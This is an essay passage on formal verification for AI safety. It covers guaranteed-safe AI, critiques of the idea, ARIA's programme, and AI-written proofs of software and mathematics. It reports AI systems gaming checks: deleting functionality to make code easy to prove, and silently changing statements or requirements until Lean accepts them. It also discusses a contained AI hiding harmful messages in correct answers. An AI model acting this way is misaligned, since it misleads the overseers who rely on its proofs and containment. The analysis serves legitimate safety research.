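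The world model, with simplified numbers, has three rules. Each megawatt of shortfall lowers the frequency by 0.01 hertz per second, and each megawatt of surplus raises it at the same rate. The battery can supply or absorb up to 20 megawatts. The rest of the island may have a shortfall or surplus of up to 10 megawatts, with no assumption about which is more likely.

The specification is that the frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz.

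Every second, the AI proposes an order for the battery, and the verifier works out the lowest and highest frequencies that could result. Say the frequency is 49.7 hertz and the AI proposes charging the battery at 15 megawatts. That would lower the frequency to 49.55, and the rest of the island could move it by another 0.1 either way, so the verifier rejects the order because the frequency could fall to 49.45. Charging at 5 megawatts would leave the frequency between 49.55 and 49.75, so the verifier would accept that order.

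A safe order is always available. Even at 49.5 hertz, supplying 10 megawatts cancels the worst possible shortfall, and at 50.5 hertz, absorbing 10 megawatts cancels the worst possible surplus. A simple backup controller can therefore take over if the AI proposes something unsafe. The specification works as a loop invariant, like the one in Hoare's division program, because if the frequency starts within the limits, every permitted order keeps it there. The proof requires no information about the AI, which could be a network of any size with any goals.

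The proof has the familiar gaps. The model assumes that the battery can always supply 20 megawatts, but a shortfall of 10 megawatts lasting an hour would drain a 10-megawatt-hour battery. The frequency would then collapse even though the proof was valid. And if the AI could also disconnect customers, it might meet the specification by cutting power to a town.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for a mistaken model. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe has a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of staying safe for n steps. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each second that a power station fails and the shortfall exceeds 10 megawatts. The guaranteed probability of safety is then about 99.6 per cent for an hour, 92 per cent for a day and practically zero for a year. The same arithmetic led Yudkowsky to demand proofs, but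 here it applies to the proofs' own assumptions. This is one reason the framework also calls for monitors that compare the model with what is happening and hand control to a backup when the two disagree.

### Dickson's objections

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gave five reasons why proofs would not soon protect people from the most serious AI threats. Omohundro answered at length in the comments. Nora Ammann, another of the framework's 17 authors, later replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

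Dickson's first objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers used formal verification to look for bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. A defective transistor could still have made the verified program fail. According to an analysis Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

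Fetzer made the same argument in 1988, including the faulty circuit. Dickson doesn't cite Fetzer, and nobody in the exchange seems to have mentioned him. Omohundro did mention the other famous critique, by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He called it a "tragic peak" of hostility to formal methods and blamed it for setting computer science back by decades. Dickson's argument is more modest than Fetzer's because it rests mainly on what engineers can model now, so better models would weaken it. But the problem is also worse than it was in 1988, when people worried about chips that failed by accident, because an AI might look for the physical conditions that make a chip fail.

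Omohundro replied that engineers use models and design rules to build bridges that stand for centuries, and that an AI could supply a proof that its bridge follows those rules. Another commenter pointed out that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stay up, and that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably follow every rule and still build in a fatal flaw. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices would not withstand powerful adversaries, and saw this as a reason to develop better models.

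They also discussed the container ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore. One commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. A proof from basic physics would be hopelessly complicated, while one from a circuit diagram would be trivial because the diagram assumes that the power supply never fails. Omohundro conceded that "we can't prevent physical failures" and that engineers can only limit their probability and the damage they do. He had said much the same in 2013, and Fetzer would have called the result a relative verification.

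Dickson's next two objections were that the worst threats are too complex to model and that nobody could collect the data such models need. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, which was about the limit of what was possible, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells that are more complicated. When Google's scientists mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes. Dickson concluded that nobody would soon prove a DNA sequence harmless to people.

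Omohundro pointed out that a proof doesn't always require a simulation. The total energy of a weight bouncing on an ideal spring never changes, which limits how far the weight can ever move. It's doubtful that anyone will find such a neat law for human biology or for a mind. Omohundro also said that a DNA synthesiser would only have to refuse any sequence that a safety board had not approved, so it wouldn't have to judge sequences itself.

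That is a sensible design and much closer to ordinary verification, but Omohundro and his co-authors had proposed more, in passages that Dickson read fairly. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of AI that would produce only biochemical designs "provably safe for humans". One of the eight examples in the 2024 framework is an agent that checks whether the risk from a given sequence stays below a set limit.

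Ammann defended the harder version, arguing that a model can be true without being exact if it claims only that a quantity stays within certain limits. The island model, for example, allows for any shortfall up to 10 megawatts without predicting one. To rule out a virus, researchers could check whether any of its proteins might help it through the outer membrane of a human cell, which requires modelling only a tiny patch of membrane. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it would not cover another danger Dickson mentions, that somebody might insert harmful DNA directly into human cells. Ammann admits that the full scheme is beyond current abilities.

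Dickson's fourth objection was that AI would help too late. Dickson granted that AI would probably get good at proofs, but expected it to help little with models and specifications until it was superhuman and already dangerous. Ammann replied that AI assistants could soon suggest parts of a model and find surprising cases for experts to consider, while people kept the final model readable. AI has since become very good at writing proofs, but this doesn't settle the disagreement, which was about producing the models and specifications.

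The last objection is that customers can't tell whether a proof describes the machine they are using. The wiring might differ from the design, and customers using an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. VIPER's buyers had the same problem. Ammann suggested using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but acknowledged that people would also need hardware that nobody had tampered with.

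Dickson was less fair about certainty, writing that advocates expected failure rates of effectively zero. That is a reasonable reading of Tegmark and Omohundro, who promised an AGI that never lies or escapes, but the 2024 framework explicitly allows proofs that the chance of failure is below some limit. Dickson answered in the comments that even a 1 per cent chance of producing a bioweapon would be unacceptable. That is true, but a proof that the chance was below one in a billion would also be probabilistic, and it would be well worth having.

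### Where a guarantee would be possible

Ammann thinks the approach suits subjects that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but she doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots, because language is too open-ended. The approach would contain a very capable AI while people extracted useful answers from it, but it wouldn't shape the AI's goals.

A clever AI might also get around containment by hiding a harmful message in a correct answer. To prevent this, Ammann would also require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then choose only whether to answer. The island's verifier doesn't meet this standard because it usually accepts many orders. It could instead accept only the cheapest safe order, provided that no two safe orders ever tied for cheapest.

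Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the framework took shape and turned down an offer of co-authorship. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objected that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model fits the world. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer this objection in their paper by arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a real advantage, but the assumptions may still be false.

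In the discussion of Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates describe well-understood, closed systems when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender answered that the paper was less than a year old and that many already funded projects should serve as tests.

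The complaint about scope seems right to me as a description of the literature,

 and it limits what the framework can promise. A verified battery controller protects nobody from an AI that manipulates people.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubted that anyone could find limits that were both true and useful. If the rest of the island's grid could be 60 megawatts short or in surplus, the frequency might move by 0.6 hertz in a second whatever the battery did, and the verifier would have to reject every order. A wider range makes the model more likely to be true but allows the AI to do less. Engineers have measurements that help them choose the range for a grid, but nobody has comparable measurements of how far a persuasive AI can change someone's mind.

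### ARIA changes its plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund risky research, tested these ideas in practice through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so help build political agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" like the island's verifier. It had three technical areas: tools for writing models, specifications and proofs; machine learning; and applications.

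ARIA cancelled the main part of the machine-learning area shortly before applications closed. It had set aside £18 million for a team that would train AI systems to use the programme's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He thought AI companies would probably soon produce the abilities he had planned to pay for, and that ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. The decision looks sensible, since a public programme had little reason to fund abilities that much richer companies were about to offer.

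The money went to the tools instead, and Dalrymple widened their purpose beyond controlling physical systems to include verifying software and hardware. His favourite candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for some connections that once ran over dedicated wires, which exposes them to attackers. He also hoped that AI companies would train their models with the tools, because a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests. That might make future models better at verification, but a programme for containing advanced AI would then be helping companies to improve it.

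Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, had become its director by May 2026, when she published a second thesis. ARIA had also chosen a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had set up DARPA's programme on hacker-resistant vehicles.

In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the programme changed its plan because AI had progressed faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely" to arrive in time. The new plan was to concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

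The second thesis is still technically ambitious. It may be impossible to write an ordinary proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, so the proposal is for AI to search for a certificate instead. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system, much like its energy. If the number keeps falling until the system reaches equilibrium, the system is stable. Floyd used a shrinking quantity in a similar way to prove that a program stops. A neural network can learn a candidate function, and a small checker can then confirm that it works.

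Ammann also treats some of the critics' points as research problems. She writes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme is research into how people can check those. Another part addresses Dickson's fifth objection through research into how an outsider can know that a proof belongs to the system in question.

The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tools but not all the money for applications. A reorganisation in August 2026 did not change the programme's active funding.

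### Retreat or change of order

ARIA's choice of cybersecurity mostly changes the order of the programme's applications. The second thesis still includes physical systems such as energy grids among its intended applications. Tegmark and Omohundro had put cybersecurity first on their list of easier problems in 2023, and the 2024 framework included replacing faulty software with verified versions. Ammann had also argued for securing computer systems before ARIA changed its plan. Proofs have their best record in software.

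The programme has, however, retreated from its original political aim. Under the first thesis, a successful demonstration would have helped persuade governments and companies to put gatekeepers between powerful AI and the world. Under the second, the programme tries to make the targets harder to attack, however AI companies choose to deploy their systems. Ammann is open about the reason for this retreat.

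Hatfield-Dodds thought better software security would be excellent but was "not really an AI safety agenda". Another commenter disagreed, because anyone who stole a well-behaved model could retrain it for their own purposes. Verified software could make such theft harder, and it could stop an AI from breaking into a water company's systems. It would not stop the AI from deceiving the company's staff, and it gives no assurance about what the AI is trying to do.

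## Proofs written by AI and what they establish

ARIA dropped its plan to train proof-writing AI because it expected companies to build it first, and by the autumn of 2026 they had. Keles wrote in December 2025 that AI was making formal verification mainstream, and in November 2026 thought this was hard to deny. Programmers had moved from asking how to prove a particular fact about their software to asking what else they could prove.

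Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe one of the company's software kits in Lean, and only a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real but say this doesn't settle whether the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. Their company sells verification, so they have a reason to stress the parts that still need experts, but the larger projects of 2026 support their view.

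### Turning crash tests into theorems

In the largest of these projects, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification start-up, used Claude to prove that certain programs never crash. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had earlier looked for compact proofs about small transformers, co-wrote Anthropic's post about the project.

They started from tests that already existed. Google's OSS-Fuzz project looks for bugs in open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Each library has one or more fuzz harnesses, short programs that take some bytes and pass them to the library's functions. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned a harness into a theorem:

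1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that make the program crash whenever it misuses memory or does something the C language leaves undefined.
2. Software combines the compiled program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem. For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program must end normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.
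3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it changes the library. The software then generates a new theorem for the changed program, and Claude tries to prove that one.

A memory error often does no visible harm during a test. The added checks make every such error cause a crash, so "never crashes" becomes a much stronger claim. Fuzzing could never try every input under 64 megabytes, because there are more than 2 to the power 500 million of them.

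The same short requirement served for 239 harnesses in 123 libraries, and nobody had to write a specification by hand. Joshua Turner's 1979 objection about the length of specifications therefore doesn't apply here.

A typical proof covers a program of 18,000 instructions and has about 600,000 lines, three times as many as the whole 2009 proof of seL4. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines, while Keles gives a billion. The lower figure fits better, since 239 proofs of 600,000 lines would come to 143 million. According to EconoTimes, the work took a few weeks. Length is a poor measure of what a proof establishes, though, and these proofs show the absence of crashes, a much weaker property than the one people proved for seL4. Lim and colleagues list the cost of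 generating the proofs among the things that still have to improve.

Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way. One was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Others appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to generate.

An AI that both repairs code and proves it correct could make the proof easier by removing functionality, since the easiest program to prove crash-free is one that does nothing. The project therefore penalised changes to the code, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and kept a log of every change for people to audit. A proof about a repaired library also doesn't help anyone still running the old version. Anthropic published the proofs for programs that had needed no changes, along with specifications that Claude had failed to prove, and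 invited others to check the work.

The models of the processor and Linux cover only programs that do one thing at a time and come as a single file containing all their library code. Most desktop computers and servers don't use RISC-V, and a proof about a RISC-V program does not carry over to the x86 program compiled from the same source, because the two consist of different instructions. In October 2026 the security company Zellic announced a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 Linux program, which it believes is the first published (Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

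### Reading from the same stream twice

Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, think fuzzing harnesses make poor specifications. A harness is built to feed random bytes to a library quickly, so it usually makes one fixed series of calls, and a proof about the harness covers only that series.

Their invented example is a library that reads a stream of bytes in pieces. Suppose the stream holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. Only 24 bytes remain after the first read, so the second should return 24. But the library compares each request with the total length of the stream instead of the number of bytes left. Since 40 is less than 64, the second read copies 40 bytes starting from position 40, and the last 16 come from beyond the end of the stream.

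The harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. Before the first read, the total length and the remaining length are the same, so the mistake has no effect. Claude could write a valid proof that this harness never crashes on any input under 64 megabytes. A programmer who saw the library described as verified might then read a stream in pieces, as the library's designers intended, and trigger the bug.

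Lim and colleagues propose "verification harnesses", which turn the input bytes into any series of calls that the library allows. The harness has to leave out forbidden calls, such as reading from a closed stream, because those would crash even a correct library. A proof would then cover every program that uses the library correctly. They have released such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges for others to prove. These are harder to prove than the old harnesses because the series of calls can be any length and the library keeps state between calls. The prover needs an invariant, as Hoare did for the division loop, which here might be that the reading position never passes the end of the stream.

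AI agents also write these harnesses, working out the library's rules from its code and documentation. Lim and colleagues then checked the results by hand. This check is important because an agent that studied the faulty code might conclude that callers are supposed to read only once, and write that into the rules. The proof would then succeed despite the bug. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had the same worry about people who adjust a specification to fit a program.

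Unlike the one in the example, many of the harnesses also check that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original, so their proofs establish that as well. Anthropic went further with the compression format zlib. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation follows the format's published standard.

The project also produced an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python. The proof could not reveal mistakes in the description itself, so the researchers tested it by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched 99.95 per cent of the time, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases.

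### An operating system in 102 days

Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT took on a more ambitious target, xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a proof of 1.6 million lines, checked by Rocq. Because the proof is about the exact bytes that the computer loads when it starts, it does not rely on the compiler being correct.

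Their main theorem is about what appears on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages, for example if it runs out of memory. This has to hold with eight processor cores working at once, and even if the power fails at any moment. A file saved before a power cut must still be there afterwards.

Claude Code helped write the proofs and many of the intermediate specifications for verifying xv6, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich devised the overall method, laid it out in detail and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the AI were about three times as long as the paper. They did not have to read the proofs because Rocq checked them. Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's post about the 123 libraries, so the two projects aren't entirely independent evidence of what AI can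 do.

The table compares both projects with seL4.

| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 | 123 libraries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 239 programs, typically 18,000 instructions |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines | About 600,000 lines per program |
| Who wrote the proof | People | Claude, following a detailed human plan | Claude |
| Time | About 20 person-years | 102 days | A few weeks |
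| Main result | The code does only what the specification allows | The kernel keeps its invariants, and the screen shows only permitted output | No crash on inputs under 64 megabytes |

If both researchers worked on nothing else for the 102 days, they spent about seven person-months. That is far less work than seL4 took, though the comparison is rough because the theorems differ and Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on many years of research, including an existing model of the processor.

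They also verified software that had not been designed for verification, changing it only to fix bugs and make a few minor adjustments, such as disabling some debugging code for students. Earlier successes had mostly depended on specialists designing the program and the proof together. Redoing a proof also takes less work now. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have already moved the entire proof from Rocq to Lean, whereas one small change to seL4 once required about a year of work on the proof.

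Their theorem limits what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, so a computer that never printed would satisfy it. Hoare's notation had a similar weakness, since it covered only runs that finish. Kaashoek and Zeldovich address the possibility of a silent system by running xv6 and observing that it responds. They haven't proved that one program cannot obtain another's secret data. And if a user overwrites the shell, the program that reads typed commands, the theorem allows any output, although the kernel itself remains protected.

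The proof uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed the kernel. It also uncovered one in the official RISC-V model, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich had planned to rely on. CompCert's model of the PowerPC had contained a similar mistake. Kaashoek and Zeldovich fixed the RISC-V bug, but the proof still assumes that the rest of that model is correct, and that their own model of the memory and devices is too.

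### An overflow underneath a verified program

Lean programs have a trusted base as well. One of them, lean-zip, compresses and decompresses files. One of its main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. (Taken alone, this would also be true of a program that left its input unchanged.)

A post on the blog kirancodes.me describes a weekend test in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip with standard fuzzing tools. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses for jobs such as reserving memory. The theorem is about ideal lists of bytes, which take up no memory, so it remains true. But an overflow in the runtime can be as useful to an attacker as one in the verified code. Most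 of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems in 2017 were also in the unverified code around the proofs.

A fault in the kernel can let a false theorem through, as happened with the Collatz conjecture in July 2026, while a runtime fault can harm people who run a verified program. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the Xena blog, thinks Lean code is important evidence that a proof is correct, but that people first have to test AI-written code in several ways. He disagrees with people who conclude from the kernel bug that a Lean proof by an AI tells us very little, especially since AIs cheat, and also with those who think that anything with Lean code must be right.

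### Finding out what an AI has proved

Buzzard's first test is whether the statement in Lean matches the statement in ordinary language. Any mathematician who knows Lean can see that the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem is wrong because it allows the numbers to be 0. Other statements are far longer. One group needed more than 10,000 lines to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, on top of Lean's standard mathematics library, which lacked some of the definitions.

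The classification of finite simple groups shows how hard it can be to check that a formal statement is right. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. An AI system built by the company Axiom has proved the theorem in Lean. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

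The existence of a proof is evidence that the definitions are correct. If one definition described the wrong group, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and nobody could prove it. But this rules out only definitions that are too narrow. If somebody defined a sporadic group so loosely that every group counted as one, the theorem would be true and easy to prove, but it would establish nothing about simple groups. People therefore still need to read the 5,600 lines, which takes a long time but much less than reading the proof.

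Sometimes the Lean code released with a paper does not state the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Buzzard counts 290 theorems among them that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of these the main theorem is missing from the code. One paper settles Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code covered the conjecture. Buyers of the VIPER chip similarly assumed too much when they read that it had a proven design.

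The same release also contains some evidence in Lean's favour. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Buzzard has no reason to think the formalised papers will fail his tests, but nobody has yet run the tests on many of them.

His second test is whether the code compiles, which means that Lean accepts it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at Claude's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which he compiled it. Lean had replaced the human readers of 1979, but at first hardly anyone outside the company had a computer large enough to run it on this proof.

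### When the translation corrects the proof

Even if the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) starts with a simple example, the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.

GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof and asked to write it in Lean. The theorem was that a polynomial p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that neither factor is negative. Both steps are wrong. At x = 0 the product is −1, while p(0) is 1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. In its Lean proof, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change. That factorisation makes the theorem obvious, because neither (x − 1)² nor x + 1 is negative when x is at least −1. Lean accepted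 the proof, which is valid and establishes the theorem but doesn't confirm the original argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important case. OpenAI has proved in Lean that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. This settles one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. OpenAI also wrote up the argument as an ordinary paper. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a certain function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5. Elsewhere, the paper and the code give different bounds on the effect of pressure and reach them by different arguments.

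None of this casts doubt on the theorem. The functions in the lemma are smooth, so they have derivatives of every order, and the Lean proof works with its weaker bounds. Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean has not checked the paper, and they say explicitly that they are not claiming it is wrong. A mathematician reusing the stronger lemma in other work would have to check it in the usual way.

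They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, even harder than the halting problem (working out whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which no computer can solve. The result covers every possible text, but the writer of a particular paper can usually explain what they meant. Meyer's theorem about deciding every formula, which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis cited against verification, has the same limitation.

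*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates each step of a student's proof into Lean and checks it. Experts judged the system's treatment unfaithful to the student's meaning for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. One common cause was a small mistake by the student, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes did not match. Lean rejected the translated step. The system then revised it until Lean accepted it, which removed the mistake, even though the system had been instructed to keep the student's meaning when the student was wrong.

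The translation was about ten times as likely to be unfaithful when there was an error to find. This is awkward for a teacher but could be worse for an engineer who describes a safety requirement in English and asks an AI for a formal version. If the requirement is inconsistent, or the program doesn't meet it, an AI that is trying to get a proof accepted has a reason to change the requirement, and the engineer would then receive a valid proof of a different requirement.

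### Proof without understanding

In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also cared about what mathematicians learn from one another's proofs, but they used this in 1979 to argue that a proof nobody reads cannot make people confident in its conclusion. The medallists complain about what people fail to learn when a machine solves a problem, and don't dispute its conclusions.

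Proof has become more attractive for software as people have come to understand their programs less well. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, points out that people understand a program less well when AI agents write it than when they write it themselves, so they need another reason to trust it. A proof can supply one. But a programmer who has read neither the code nor the 600,000 lines of proof relies entirely on the specification, and will find it harder to notice what the specification leaves out.
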